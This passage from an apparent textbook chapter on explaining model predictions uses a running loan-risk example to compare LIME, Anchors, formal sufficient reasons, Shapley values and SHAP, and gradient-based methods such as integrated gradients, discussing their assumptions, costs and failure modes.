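Suppose a model adds one point of risk for each percentage point in an applicant's debt ratio, and the average ratios in the four bins are 10, 20, 30 and 50 percent. For an applicant in the second bin, if the bins have equal weights, the other three average 30 and the coefficient is −10. If the kernel is narrow enough to exclude the top bin, the other two average 20 and the coefficient is zero, so debt ratio disappears from the explanation even though the prediction still depends on it just as much.

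Garreau and von Luxburg produced the same effect in a simulation with the model 10x₁ − 10x₂ and eight irrelevant features. At a width of 1, the expected coefficients were 11.4 and −4.1, even though the two features matter equally. At a width of 0.53, only the second feature's coefficient vanished. They advise against overinterpreting the size of LIME's coefficients. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (2020) shows that the number of bins and their boundaries also affect the coefficients, and *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (2020) shows that width matters for text too.

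LIME can also give different explanations when an analyst runs it twice with the same settings, because it generates the altered copies at random. Garreau and von Luxburg proved that, for linear models, this random error shrinks with the square root of the number of copies, so using four times as many copies halves it. Using more copies takes longer. In 2016, explaining one prediction of a 1,000-tree forest with 5,000 copies took under three seconds on a laptop, while explaining one from a large image network took about ten minutes.

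*When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (2026) measures this instability by running LIME several times and averaging the rank correlation between every pair of runs. The average is 1 if all runs rank the parts in the same order. *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (2026) proposes another measure and finds that its value for LIME depends little on the number of runs, so checking stability need not take many runs. Stable explanations can still be wrong. In the simulation with a width of 0.53, extra copies only make LIME omit the second feature more consistently.

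### Copies that resemble nobody

LIME's software draws each feature of a table row separately, so its copies can be as unrealistic as shuffled data. *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI* (2026) measured the consequences for 250 predictions of income from census data. It compared LIME's sampling with joint resampling, which keeps realistic combinations of features together.

| | LIME's own sampling | Joint sampling |
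|---|---|---|
| Copies that an anomaly detector flagged | 35.9% | 4.2% |
| Surrogate's average error for the person in question | 8.9 points | 4.3 points |
| Surrogate outputs below 0 or above 100 percent | 18.1% | 3.6% |

The detector flagged 10.1 percent of real people whose records it had not seen. For 90 percent of people, the two kinds of sampling led to different top features, so the main reason they received would have depended on which kind was used. Few users of LIME ever examine this choice. The two kinds of sampling also differ in how far the copies spread from the original, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of unrealistic combinations.

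### SLIME: a formula in place of a line

No kernel allows a linear surrogate to represent an interaction. SLIME, which Fong and Motani introduced in 2025, replaces the linear model with a formula s found by symbolic regression. ("Supralocal" is the first word of its full name, and it is a different method from *s-LIME*.) It fits the formula to random points around the input and to the input's nearest neighbours in the real data, by minimizing

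Σ π(z) (f(z) − s(z))² over the random points + M Σ (f(z) − s(z))² over the neighbours

The analyst chooses M, which sets how much the real neighbours count.

In *SymTorch*, Tan and colleagues compared SLIME with LIME on neural networks trained on eight datasets, using five inputs from each. On the two datasets with numerical outcomes, local R-squared was negative for nine of the ten inputs with LIME and four with SLIME. A negative value means that a constant equal to the local average would have fitted better. For one neighbourhood in California, R-squared was 0.81 with SLIME and −6.64 with LIME.

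The comparison probably exaggerates the value of formulas. SLIME trained on points from the same small region as the test points, while LIME ran with its default settings, which sample values from across the dataset. A linear model fitted to SLIME's points would have separated the effect of the formula from that of the neighbourhood.

Tan and colleagues also state that SLIME did better on every measure, but their detailed results contain exceptions. On the census data, SLIME's average logistic loss was 3.7, compared with 0.7 for LIME, mostly because of one very bad formula.

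The formulas are also harder to read than a list of weights. The one for a German credit applicant combines ten variables in nested products, so it loses much of the simplicity that makes a local surrogate useful.

### Anchors

A linear explanation does not indicate which other inputs it applies to. In a review that contains the phrase "not bad", LIME may correctly give "not" a positive weight, but a reader would be wrong to apply that weight to "not good". Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Anchors*, proposed explaining a prediction with a rule, called an anchor. As long as the rule's conditions hold, changes to the rest of the input almost never alter the prediction. The rule "if the review contains 'not' and 'bad', the prediction is positive" is an anchor for the "not bad" review, and a reader can see that it does not apply to "not good". *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026)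 notes that the anchor method uses altered copies of the input, much as LIME does, but does not produce a number for each feature.

Two quantities describe such a rule:

- **Precision** is the share of altered copies matching the rule that get the same prediction as the original.
- **Coverage** is the share of all altered copies that match the rule.

An anchor must have a precision of at least τ, which Ribeiro and colleagues set at 95 percent. Among the rules that qualify, the one with the highest coverage is best.

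Suppose the lender labels an applicant "high risk" if the loan model gives her a risk above 50 percent, so that only applicants with both problems get the label. If the four kinds of applicant are equally common, the candidate rules are:

| Applicant | Rule | Precision | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both problems | Late payments | 50% | 50% |
| Both problems | High debt | 50% | 50% |
| Both problems | Late payments and high debt | 100% | 25% |
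| Neither problem | No conditions | 75% | 100% |
| Neither problem | No late payments | 100% | 50% |
| Neither problem | Low debt | 100% | 50% |

The anchor for the applicant with both problems needs both conditions. An anchor for the applicant with neither problem needs only one condition, and the two possible anchors are equally good.

Precision depends on the mix of applicants as well as the model. If one applicant in ten has late payments, one in ten has high debt, and the two are independent, then 99 percent of applicants are not high risk. The rule with no conditions then qualifies as an anchor for the applicant with neither problem, though it is useless as an explanation. If 96 percent of applicants with late payments also had high debt, "late payments" alone would be an anchor for the applicant with both problems, even though the model assigns a risk of only 30 percent to applicants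 with late payments and low debt.

The search for an anchor starts with an empty rule and adds one condition at a time. The algorithm estimates each candidate rule's precision by running the model on altered copies of the input that satisfy the rule. To reduce the number of queries, it uses most of them on the candidates that are hardest to tell apart, and it keeps the ten best rules at each length. It accepts a rule only when the estimates show with 95 percent confidence that the precision is above τ. In 2018, each explanation took between a few seconds and a few minutes.

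Some of the anchors exposed serious flaws. One anchor for a model that predicts rearrest was "male, black, 1 to 5 priors, not married, and crime not against property", which shows that the model used race. For a system that answers questions about photographs, the single word "What" was an anchor for the answer "dog" on one picture, and the system also answered "dog" when asked "What toenail is paired in this flowchart?"

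### A comparison with readers

Ribeiro and colleagues tested anchors against LIME with 26 students who had taken or were taking a machine learning course. Each student saw some of a model's predictions and one explanation, then predicted the model's output for new inputs. They could also answer "I don't know".

| Model | Answered, LIME | Correct when answered, LIME | Answered, anchors | Correct when answered, anchors |
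|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 89% | 68% | 43% | 100% |
| Rearrest | 55% | 98% | 25% | 98% |
| Questions about photo 1 | 72% | 58% | 32% | 93% |
| Questions about photo 2 | 54% | 76% | 27% | 99% |

The main benefit of anchors was that students knew when not to guess. Students who used LIME predicted more outputs correctly because they attempted many more. For income, they were right in about 61 percent of all cases, compared with 43 percent for students with anchors, but they were confidently wrong in about 28 percent, while students with anchors made no errors.

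The advantage did not hold in every case. After a second explanation, precision with LIME was slightly higher on income (90 percent, compared with 87) but much lower on rearrest (73 percent, compared with 96).

### Where anchors fail

When an input is near a model's decision boundary, almost any change to it changes the prediction, so the anchor has to include most of the input. An income model gave one man a 57 percent chance of earning over $50,000, and the anchor for that prediction had nine conditions, including his race, age range and capital losses. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest that LIME may be more useful in such cases. In tests for *ReasonX* (2026), a method that derives rules from a surrogate tree, requiring higher precision also made anchors longer and lowered their coverage.

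Anchors for different people can also contradict each other. Ribeiro and colleagues thought this unlikely, but Siala and colleagues repeated the original experiments with four kinds of model on three datasets and found conflicts in all twelve combinations. Between 0.25 and 9.4 percent of the pairs of anchors with different predictions could apply to the same input. Few real inputs should be affected, because any input that matches both anchors is an exception to one of them, and each anchor allows exceptions in at most about 5 percent of the copies it covers.

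Those exceptions are also a problem in theory. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) proves that an anchor with less than perfect precision is uninformative if the model could be a decision tree of any depth. Such a tree can make any predictions on a given set of inputs and still satisfy the anchor on average, so the exceptions could include the person a reader wants to compare with the original applicant. The anchor is informative if the tree's depth is limited or the anchor has no exceptions.

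### Sufficient reasons that a solver can prove

A formal sufficient reason allows no exceptions. It is a set of features S such that

for every input x: if x agrees with the original on all features in S, the model gives x the same prediction

and no feature can leave S without making this false. Researchers also call it an abductive explanation. *FAME* (2026) attributes the definition to Ignatiev and colleagues (2019).

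To find one, an analyst writes the model as a set of logical conditions and uses a solver, a program that either finds an input meeting given conditions or proves that none exists. The analyst starts with all the features fixed and tries freeing them one at a time. Each time, the solver looks for an input that has the same values for the features still fixed but gets a different prediction. If none exists, the feature stays free.

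For the loan applicant with both problems, the predicted risk can fall to 20 percent if late payments are allowed to vary, and to 30 percent if debt is. Neither risk is high, so both features must stay fixed, and her sufficient reason contains both.

For the applicant with neither problem, freeing late payments allows risks of 10 and 30 percent. Neither risk is high, so late payments can stay free. Freeing debt too would allow a risk of 70 percent, so the reason is "low debt". If the analyst had tried debt first, the reason would have been "no late payments". Both reasons are complete and correct, but a reader who sees only one might think that the other feature does not matter.

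Unlike the anchors, these reasons do not change with how common each kind of applicant is. But "every input" includes people who could not exist, which can make the reasons longer than necessary. Siala and colleagues add constraints to exclude such people, such as that an unemployed person cannot have a salary above $50,000. If the analyst adds the constraint that late payments and high debt always occur together, "late payments" alone is a sufficient reason for the applicant with both problems, though the proof then depends on that constraint being true.

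The solver needs a full description of the model, not just its answers to queries. The calculation is also hard, as it is for rule lists, and exact methods do not scale to large neural networks. Some methods build on neural network verification tools, which *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (2026) describes as giving provable guarantees over a continuous region of inputs.

*FAME* avoids some of the computation by calculating a range guaranteed to contain every output the network could give when some features vary. If no output in the range would change the prediction, the explanation can leave those features out. The range may be wider than necessary, so *FAME* can keep features that an exact method would drop, but it can estimate how many. It produced the first such explanations for a ResNet, a standard type of deep image network, on a dataset of small photographs.

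### Cost, guarantees and length

| | LIME | Anchor | Formal sufficient reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loan applicant with both problems | 40 for late payments, 30 for high debt | Late payments and high debt | Late payments and high debt |
| Access to the model | Queries | Queries | Full description |
| Cost | Seconds to minutes | Seconds to minutes | Often infeasible for large networks |
| Guarantee | None for the applicant's own prediction | Few exceptions among sampled copies, with high confidence | No exceptions among allowed inputs |
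| Length | The analyst sets a limit | As long as the precision requires | As long as the proof requires |

Neither kind of rule covers what happens when its conditions fail. "No late payments" guarantees that an applicant is not high risk, but half of the applicants who break the rule are not high risk either, if the four kinds of applicant are equally common. *Regional Explanations via Causal Sufficiency and Necessity* (Chen, Liang and colleagues, 2026) therefore looks for regions of inputs that are both sufficient and necessary for a given range of outputs. It scores a region by multiplying the share of inputs inside it whose outputs fall in that range by the share of inputs outside it whose outputs do not. "No late payments" scores 1 × 0.5 = 0.5 as an explanation of "not high risk". "Late payments and high debt" scores 1 × 1 = 1 as an explanation of "high risk", so an applicant with both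 problems could infer that fixing either one would be enough to no longer be high risk.

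## Shapley values and SHAP

The loan applicant with both problems has a predicted risk of 70 percent, 60 points higher than for someone with neither. Clearing her payment record alone would lower the risk by 50 points, and paying off her debt alone would lower it by 40. These effects add up to 90, so they can't be shares of the 60-point difference. Shapley values divide such a difference into shares that add up to it.

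### Sharing a payout

The mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced the method in 1953 for cooperative games, in which players earn a payout together. It has since become a central concept in game theory, with uses in economics and politics, according to Hart (2008), in *Shapley Value*. A function v gives the payout v(S) that any group S of players could earn. What a player adds depends on who has already joined, so Shapley averaged it over every order in which the players could join. With n players, the share of player i is

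φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × (v(S with i) − v(S))

The sum covers every group S without player i, and |S| is the number of players in S. The fraction is the share of all orderings of the players in which exactly the members of S come before i.

To explain a prediction, we treat the features as players. The payout v(S) is the model's output when the features in S have the applicant's values and the others are "absent". Suppose an absent feature is set to 0, so the baseline is an applicant with neither problem.

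| Order | Late payments add | High debt adds |
|---|---|---|
| Late payments first | 20 | 40 |
| High debt first | 50 | 10 |
| Average | 35 | 25 |

Late payments get 35 points and high debt gets 25, which together make 60.

Shapley proved that only this formula satisfies four conditions, or axioms, which *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* (2023) sets out for model explanations:

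- **Efficiency:** the shares add up to the whole payout.
- **Symmetry:** two players who add the same amount to every group get equal shares.
- **Dummy:** a player who never adds anything gets nothing.
- **Linearity:** if a game is the sum of two games, each player's share is the sum of her shares in the two.

The axioms alone determine the shares in the loan model. By linearity, we can divide each term separately. High debt is a dummy in the term 20L, so late payments get all 20 points. Likewise, high debt gets all 10 points of 10D. The two features play identical roles in 30LD, so by symmetry each gets 15. The totals are 35 for late payments and 25 for high debt. Without symmetry, other answers would be possible. For example, always adding late payments first would give them 20 points and high debt 40, which satisfies the other three axioms.

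Linearity may seem more like a mathematical convenience than a requirement of fairness. Young showed in *Axiomatizing the Shapley Value Without Linearity* that a monotonicity condition can replace both linearity and the dummy axiom. Roughly, a player's share must not fall if what she adds to each group stays the same or grows.

### Ways to remove a feature

Most models need a value for every input, and the axioms don't determine what value to use when a feature is removed. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) compares three main options.

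With a **fixed baseline**, absent features take their values from a single input, which the analyst can choose to suit the question. An applicant can't undo past late payments, so a lender might compare her with someone who has the same late payments but low debt. Debt then gets the whole 40-point difference.

With **independent draws**, absent features take their values from people picked at random from the data, and the analyst averages the predictions. The resulting shares equal the average of the fixed-baseline shares over everyone in the data.

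With **conditional draws**, the analyst picks only people who match the applicant on the features that are present.

The choice matters most when features are correlated. Suppose again that late payments and high debt always occur together, and that half of all applicants have both problems. The loan model and the formula 10 + 60L then agree on every real applicant. For an applicant with both problems, the shares are:

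| Absent features | Loan model: late payments, debt | 10 + 60L: late payments, debt |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed baseline (neither problem) | 35, 25 | 60, 0 |
| Independent draws | 17.5, 12.5 | 30, 0 |
| Conditional draws | 15, 15 | 15, 15 |

The last two rows add up to 30, the difference between her predicted risk of 70 percent and the average prediction of 40 percent. With conditional draws, everyone who matches her on one feature also matches her on the other. Whichever feature comes first therefore raises the expected risk from 40 to 70, and the second adds nothing. Averaged over both orders, debt gets 15 points even in a formula that does not use it.

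This does not break the dummy axiom, because the axiom applies to the game v, not to the model. Debt is not a dummy in the conditional game, because knowing an applicant's debt changes the expected prediction. But a reader checking that a model ignores a feature such as sex could wrongly conclude that the model uses it.

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) use a similar example in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* to make a causal argument for independent draws. They argue that to find out how an input affects a model's output, we should set that input and leave the others as they would have been. Conditional draws also change the other inputs, so they mix the effect of one feature with the effects of everything correlated with it. The argument requires no assumptions about what causes defaults in the world, because it concerns only the effect of the model's inputs on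 its output.

Like ordinary shuffling, independent draws can produce combinations of features that no real person has. The loan model's values of 17.5 and 12.5 therefore depend partly on its predictions for applicants with only one problem. Conditional draws avoid such applicants, so they give both models the same Shapley values.

Conditional draws are harder to carry out. If nobody else in the data has exactly the applicant's income, age or debt ratio, fixing any one of these leaves only her own record. The first feature in each order then gets the whole difference, so averaging over the orders gives every feature an equal share regardless of the model. Sundararajan and Najmi point out that adding a tiny amount of noise to the data is enough to cause this. An analyst can instead average over people who are merely similar, but the shares then depend on how similar they have to be. In Sundararajan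 and Najmi's test on 442 diabetes patients, a lasso model had dropped seven of ten features, but conditional draws still gave those seven credit.

Janzing and colleagues' argument is convincing if the goal is to learn which features a model uses, provided that the model behaves sensibly on unusual combinations of feature values. Conditional shares are better suited to showing what can be learned about a person's prediction from each fact about her.

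Even without correlation, a Shapley value can be hard to interpret. Late payments account for 35 of the applicant's 60 points, but no change to her record would lower her risk by 35 points. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) considers a model that multiplies independent features, each with an average of zero. If any feature is absent, the average output is zero, so all features get equal shares, whatever their values. For the input 10, 1 and 1, each gets a third of the output. Shapley values are easier to interpret in a linear model. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) notes that, with independent draws, a feature's share is its weight multiplied by the gap between its value and its average.

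### Computing the shares

With 30 features there are more than a billion groups of features, and the model may have to make hundreds of predictions for each one. Lundberg and Lee made the method practical with SHAP (Shapley additive explanations), which they introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017). They defined SHAP values with conditional draws, but their software approximated those draws with independent ones.

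Their general-purpose algorithm, KernelSHAP, is a version of LIME with a particular kernel. It samples groups of features, runs the model with the other features absent, and fits an additive formula to the results by weighted regression. *Improving KernelSHAP* (2020) explains that the weights determine what the coefficients mean. For d features, the coefficients equal the Shapley values if a group of size s has the weight

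(d − 1) / (C(d, s) × s × (d − s))

where C(d, s) is the number of groups of that size. With ten features, a group of one or nine has 70 times the weight of a group of five. The weight is infinite for the empty and full groups, so, as *Local Additive Feature Attribution* notes, the algorithm requires the formula to match the model exactly on those two.

In the loan model with a fixed baseline, this means that the constant is 10 and the two shares add up to 60. The two groups with one feature have equal weight, so the regression minimizes

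(20 − φ_L)² + (10 − φ_D)²

Without a constraint, the regression would set the shares to 20 and 10, but they have to total 60. It splits the missing 30 points equally, which gives 35 and 25 again.

TreeSHAP computes exact Shapley values for tree ensembles without sampling. *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (2018) describes how it sends all groups of features down a tree at once and tracks the proportion that reaches each leaf. By linearity, the Shapley values for an ensemble are the sums of those for its trees. The running time grows with TLD², where T is the number of trees, L the largest number of leaves in any tree and D the maximum depth. For 1,000 trees with 32 leaves and a depth of five, this is about 800,000 steps, regardless of the number of features.

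The first version filled in absent features using the tree's own branches. Lundberg told Sundararajan and Najmi that it assumed "the distribution generated by the tree", which differs from both kinds of draw above. Janzing and colleagues report that the software later switched to independent draws, so two versions of the tool could explain the same prediction differently.

Newer estimators are more accurate when the number of queries is limited. Leverage SHAP (Musco and Witter, 2025) solves the same regression as KernelSHAP but chooses groups by how much they can influence the fit. *RelShap* (2026) notes that this gives provable accuracy guarantees. *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values* (2025) first fits a simple linear or tree model to the sampled payouts, then uses its predictions to adjust the estimates. A closer fit leaves less to estimate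 by random sampling.

Conditional draws also require an estimate of how the features depend on one another. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) uses large pretrained models for this.

### An objection from logic

Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, argue that SHAP can mislead even when the calculation is exact. Their simplest example is a model with two yes-or-no features:

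| First feature | Second feature | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 0 | 0 | −0.5 |

The task is to explain the output for the first row. The output is 1 whenever the first feature is 1, so the first feature alone is a sufficient reason. Létoffé and colleagues call a feature irrelevant to a prediction if it belongs to no sufficient reason. The second feature is therefore irrelevant here.

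If the four inputs are equally common, the average output is 0.75. Fixing only the first feature at 1 changes the average to 1, and fixing only the second changes it to 1.25. The first feature therefore adds 0.25 if it is fixed first and subtracts 0.25 if it is fixed second, so its Shapley value is 0. The second feature adds 0.5 if it is fixed first and nothing if it is fixed second, so its Shapley value is 0.25. The second feature gets all the credit, even though fixing the first at 1 guarantees the output regardless of the second.

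Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) proved in *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* that yes-or-no functions with such faults exist for any number of features above two or three, so the problem is not limited to small tables. Létoffé and colleagues describe continuous models with the same problem. These proofs don't show how often it occurs in models trained on real data.

The attributions in this example also depend on what the input is compared with. The first feature's share of the difference in output is −0.5 when the input is compared with the third row and +0.5 when it is compared with the fourth. Its Shapley value is 0 because these two shares cancel out in the average, much as partial dependence can be flat when individual curves cross. The second feature is irrelevant to this prediction, but the model uses it whenever the first feature is 0. The Shapley values correctly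 divide the difference between this output and the average output, but they don't identify what guarantees the output.

The critics accept part of this reply. In *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024), they blame the choice of game, not Shapley's formula. They propose a game in which v(S) is 1 if fixing the features in S guarantees the prediction and 0 otherwise. With this game, the first feature in the example gets 1 and the second gets 0.

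The new game has its own drawbacks. For the loan applicant whom the lender labels "high risk", late payments and debt guarantee the label only together, so each gets a half. The shares no longer show that late payments raise her risk more than debt does. *Shapley Revisited* (2025) also points out that deciding whether a feature is relevant is NP-hard even for very simple kinds of classifier. Unless P = NP, therefore, no score that is zero for exactly the irrelevant features can be computed quickly in general.

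Létoffé and colleagues' tool, nuSHAP, estimates the new scores by sampling, and for complex models it checks the guarantee only on a sample of inputs. They compared its top five features with SHAP's on 11 datasets, using a measure of overlap that is 1 for identical rankings. The average overlap ranged from 0 for a network that recognises handwritten digits to 0.84 for a decision tree that classifies irises. Their conclusion that there is "essentially no correlation" between the tools is too strong given the results on the simplest datasets. Low overlap also does not show which tool is wrong, since the two measure different things.

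### Rankings that change with retraining

SHAP feature rankings can also change when a lender retrains its model. Analysts usually rank a model's features by averaging each feature's absolute SHAP values over many people. In the earlier example, the two credit bureaus' late-payment records, L₁ and L₂, almost always agree, so one training run may produce a formula close to 15 + 35L₁ and the next, with a different random seed, a formula close to 15 + 35L₂. The first bureau's record then ranks at the top for one model and near the bottom for the other.

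Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, proved that no way of ranking features can avoid this without giving something up. They define three properties:

- A ranking is **faithful** to a model if it puts one feature above another whenever the model relies on it more.
- It is **stable** if it is the same for every model that the training procedure could produce.
- It is **complete** if it puts one feature of every pair above the other, with no ties.

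The theorem assumes that, for some two features, such as L₁ and L₂, training can produce one model that relies more on L₁ and another that relies more on L₂. A complete ranking has to place one of these features above the other. Suppose it places L₁ above L₂ for the first model. If the ranking is stable, it does the same for the second model. But that model relies more on L₂, so the ranking is not faithful to it. By the same argument, a stable ranking that places L₂ above L₁ is not faithful to the first model.

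Caraker and colleagues checked the proof in Lean, a language for computer-verified mathematics. The proof does not use Shapley values, so it applies equally to permutation importance or any other score. It does not use correlation either; correlation matters only because it makes the proof's assumption likely to hold. If two features are interchangeable in the data, swapping their roles in a model gives an equally accurate model that ranks them in the opposite order. But if one of two correlated features is a much cleaner measurement than the other, every training run may produce a model that ranks it higher, and a ranking of the two can then have all three properties.

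How unevenly a model uses two correlated features depends on how it learns. The lasso is the extreme case because it tends to drop one bureau entirely. In boosting, the feature that the first tree picks takes most of the shared signal, so later trees gain less from splitting on the other. Caraker and colleagues' formula predicts that at a correlation of 0.9 the favoured feature gets 5.3 times as many splits. They measured a ratio of 2.0 for trees with one split and 1.3 for trees of depth three, so the effect exists but is much smaller than their simplest theory implies. Random forests train their trees independently, so the imbalance shrinks as they add trees.

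Switching to conditional draws doesn't always remove the problem. When two features are perfectly correlated, their conditional shares are equal whichever one the model uses. But Caraker and colleagues prove that when the correlation is imperfect and the features have equal causal effects, their order can still flip.

To see how common instability is, they trained 20 boosted tree models on each of 77 public datasets, changing only the random seed. They counted a dataset as unstable if more than 10 percent of its models disagreed with the majority about which feature mattered more in at least one pair of features with a correlation above 0.5. Of the 77 datasets, 52 (68 percent) were unstable. Instability affected 35 percent of the datasets with fewer than 20 features and 93 percent of the rest.

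The 68 percent figure is the share of datasets with at least one unstable pair of features, even if that pair is near the bottom of the ranking. Caraker and colleagues introduce it as the share in which the most important feature changes, which the survey did not measure. Datasets with more features also have more chances to be counted, since 20 features form 190 pairs. The result does show that analysts should not trust the order of two correlated features from a single model without checking it. In a well-known breast cancer dataset, the perimeter and area of the largest cell nuclei have a correlation of 0.98, and 48 percent of models disagreed with the majority about which mattered more.

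### Averaging over retrained models

Caraker and colleagues' remedy, called DASH, gives up completeness. The analyst trains about 25 models with different seeds, calculates each feature's importance in every model and averages the results. For each pair of features, she then computes

Z = |average difference in importance| / (standard deviation of the difference / √25)

and reports a tie if Z is below 1.96. This test is necessary because two equally important features will almost never have exactly equal averages.

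On artificial data with a correlation of 0.9, averaging 25 models reduced the rate at which pairs of features changed order from 18.7 to 3.7 percent. Calculating SHAP values for one model on repeated random samples of the data made no difference, because the instability comes from training, not from errors in the SHAP values.

To keep the chance of ranking two features in the wrong order below 5 percent, the analyst needs to average their importance over about 2.71σ²/Δ² models, where Δ is the true difference in importance and σ is how much that difference varies between models. If Δ is half of σ, 11 models are enough. For the perimeter and area of the cell nuclei, Δ is only 0.15 times σ, and the formula gives 120. The order of that pair still flipped 29.8 percent of the time with averages of 25 models, though not with averages of 50. For measurements this similar, reporting a tie is more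 sensible than training more models.

As with permutation importance, an option that takes less work is to treat correlated features as a group. In the example with two bureaus, their shares add up to nearly the same total whichever formula the lender ends up with.

The averaged ranking describes what models trained in this way tend to rely on, which is useful to a scientist looking for predictors that other studies will also find. But it may be wrong about the model a lender uses. If that model relies entirely on the first bureau, a tie between the bureaus in the averaged ranking would mislead an applicant who wants to know which record to correct. She needs the shares from the model that scored her, even if the next version would give different ones.

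## Gradient-based attribution and saliency maps

Shapley values take too long to compute for most images. A picture of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 features, and adding them one at a time in just one order takes 10,000 runs of the model. Someone with access to a neural network's internals can instead compute its gradient for all the pixels in one backward pass.

A gradient is a list of derivatives, one for each input. Each derivative is the rate at which the output changes when that input changes slightly and the others stay the same. To find the gradient of the loan model, we can treat L and D as continuous, for example as ratings from 0 to 1 of how serious an applicant's late payments and debts are. The derivative for L is then 20 + 30D, and the derivative for D is 10 + 30L. For the applicant with both problems, the derivatives are 50 and 40, so lowering L from 1 to 0.99 would lower her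 risk by half a point. For an applicant with neither problem, they are 20 and 10.

### Saliency maps from one backward pass

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, used gradients to make saliency maps, pictures that show which pixels most affect an image classifier's output. The steps are:

1. Run the network on the image and take its score for one class, such as "dog".
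2. Calculate the derivative of that score with respect to every pixel value. This is the same calculation as in training, except that the weights stay fixed.
3. Take the absolute value of each derivative. In a colour image, each pixel has three values, so keep the largest of the three.
4. Display the results as a picture, with brighter spots for larger derivatives.

The weights of a linear model show how much each pixel matters. A deep network is not linear, but close to any one image it behaves approximately like a linear model whose weights are the gradient of the network's output with respect to the pixels. A saliency map shows the size of this gradient at each pixel. These maps carry information about where objects are. In a 2013 competition to locate objects in photographs, a procedure that used saliency maps from a network trained only on labels for whole images had an error rate of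 46.4 percent. The winner had an error rate of 29.9 percent.

Taking absolute values discards the direction of the effect. This often makes sense for photographs because brightening a ball may raise the score for "ball" on a dark background and lower it on a bright one (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, *SmoothGrad*, 2017).

### When an important input has no gradient

The derivative with respect to a feature can be zero even when the feature has affected the prediction, a problem called saturation. Suppose a lender's model adds 10 points of risk for each late payment up to five, and nothing after that. For an applicant with eight late payments, the derivative is zero because one more or one fewer would not change her risk, yet her late payments have added 50 points to it.

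Gradients in classifiers are often small because the function that turns a score into a probability flattens out at both ends. In logistic regression, the derivative of the probability p with respect to a feature is p(1 − p) times the feature's weight, which is a quarter of the weight at 50 percent and about a thousandth of it at 99.9 percent. Simonyan and colleagues used the gradient of the score instead, which avoids this flattening but not any that occurs in earlier layers.

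A variation, gradient times input, multiplies each derivative by the feature's value. In a linear model this gives weight times value, which is exactly what the feature adds to the output. In the loan model, it gives the applicant with both problems 50 points for late payments and 40 for debt. The total is 90 instead of 60 because both derivatives include the 30 points from the interaction. The saturated applicant still gets 8 × 0 = 0.

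For images, multiplying by the input makes maps look sharper, but some of the sharpness comes from the picture itself. A pixel with a value of zero gets no attribution, however the network uses it. If black is encoded as zero, the map for a black ball on a white background can never highlight the ball.

### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, dealt with saturation by collecting gradients along a path from a baseline x′ to the input x. The attribution of feature i is

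IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

To calculate it, an analyst

1. chooses a baseline, such as an all-black image,
2. creates a series of inputs at equal steps along the straight line from the baseline to the real input,
3. calculates the gradient at each of them, and
4. averages the gradients and multiplies each average by the difference between the feature's real value and its baseline value.

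For the loan applicant, the baseline is an applicant with neither problem, and L and D both equal α along the path from (0, 0) to (1, 1). The derivatives with respect to L and D are 20 + 30α and 10 + 30α. Their averages, 35 and 25, add up to the 60-point difference. The method also handles the applicant with eight late payments. The derivative is 10 for the first five eighths of the path and zero afterwards, so the attribution is 8 × 10 × 5/8 = 50 points.

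A computer can take only a limited number of steps. With ten steps, using the gradient at the end of each, the loan attributions are 36.5 and 26.5. Their total of 63 is 5 percent too high. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually brought the total within 5 percent of the correct value, though they used up to 1,000 for a translation system. They advise checking the total each time and adding steps if it is off.

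They justified the method with axioms, as Shapley had done. Three of them are:

- **Sensitivity:** if the input and the baseline differ in only one feature and have different outputs, that feature gets a non-zero attribution. Plain gradients break this axiom when they saturate.
- **Implementation invariance:** two networks that give the same output for every possible input get the same attributions, however their insides differ.
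- **Completeness:** this is Shapley's efficiency axiom under another name, so the attributions add up to the difference from the baseline's output.

Many other paths also satisfy these axioms. For example, if L rises from 0 to 1 before D starts to rise, the shares are the same as when late payments come first in the Shapley calculation. Sundararajan and colleagues argued for the straight line because it is the only single path that always gives equal attributions to two features with identical roles and values. But an average over several paths can also do this, and Shapley values are such an average.

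Other researchers later found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims for integrated gradients. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) gives sets of axioms that only integrated gradients satisfies within a class of attribution methods. One set consists of linearity, completeness, the dummy axiom and a condition that combines symmetry with monotonicity.

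### Agreement with Shapley values

The attributions of 35 and 25 are also the Shapley values for this applicant and baseline. Both methods give each feature the points from its own term and half of the 30 points from the interaction. Integrated gradients split the interaction equally because L and D rise at the same rate along the line. The two methods agree for any formula whose terms only multiply different features together, without squares or other nonlinear functions of a single feature.

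Suppose the last term of the loan model were 30L²D. All four yes-or-no applicants would have the same risks as before, so the Shapley values, which depend only on those four, would still be 35 and 25. Integrated gradients would give 40 and 20 because the path also runs through applicants with moderate problems, whose risks the new term changes.

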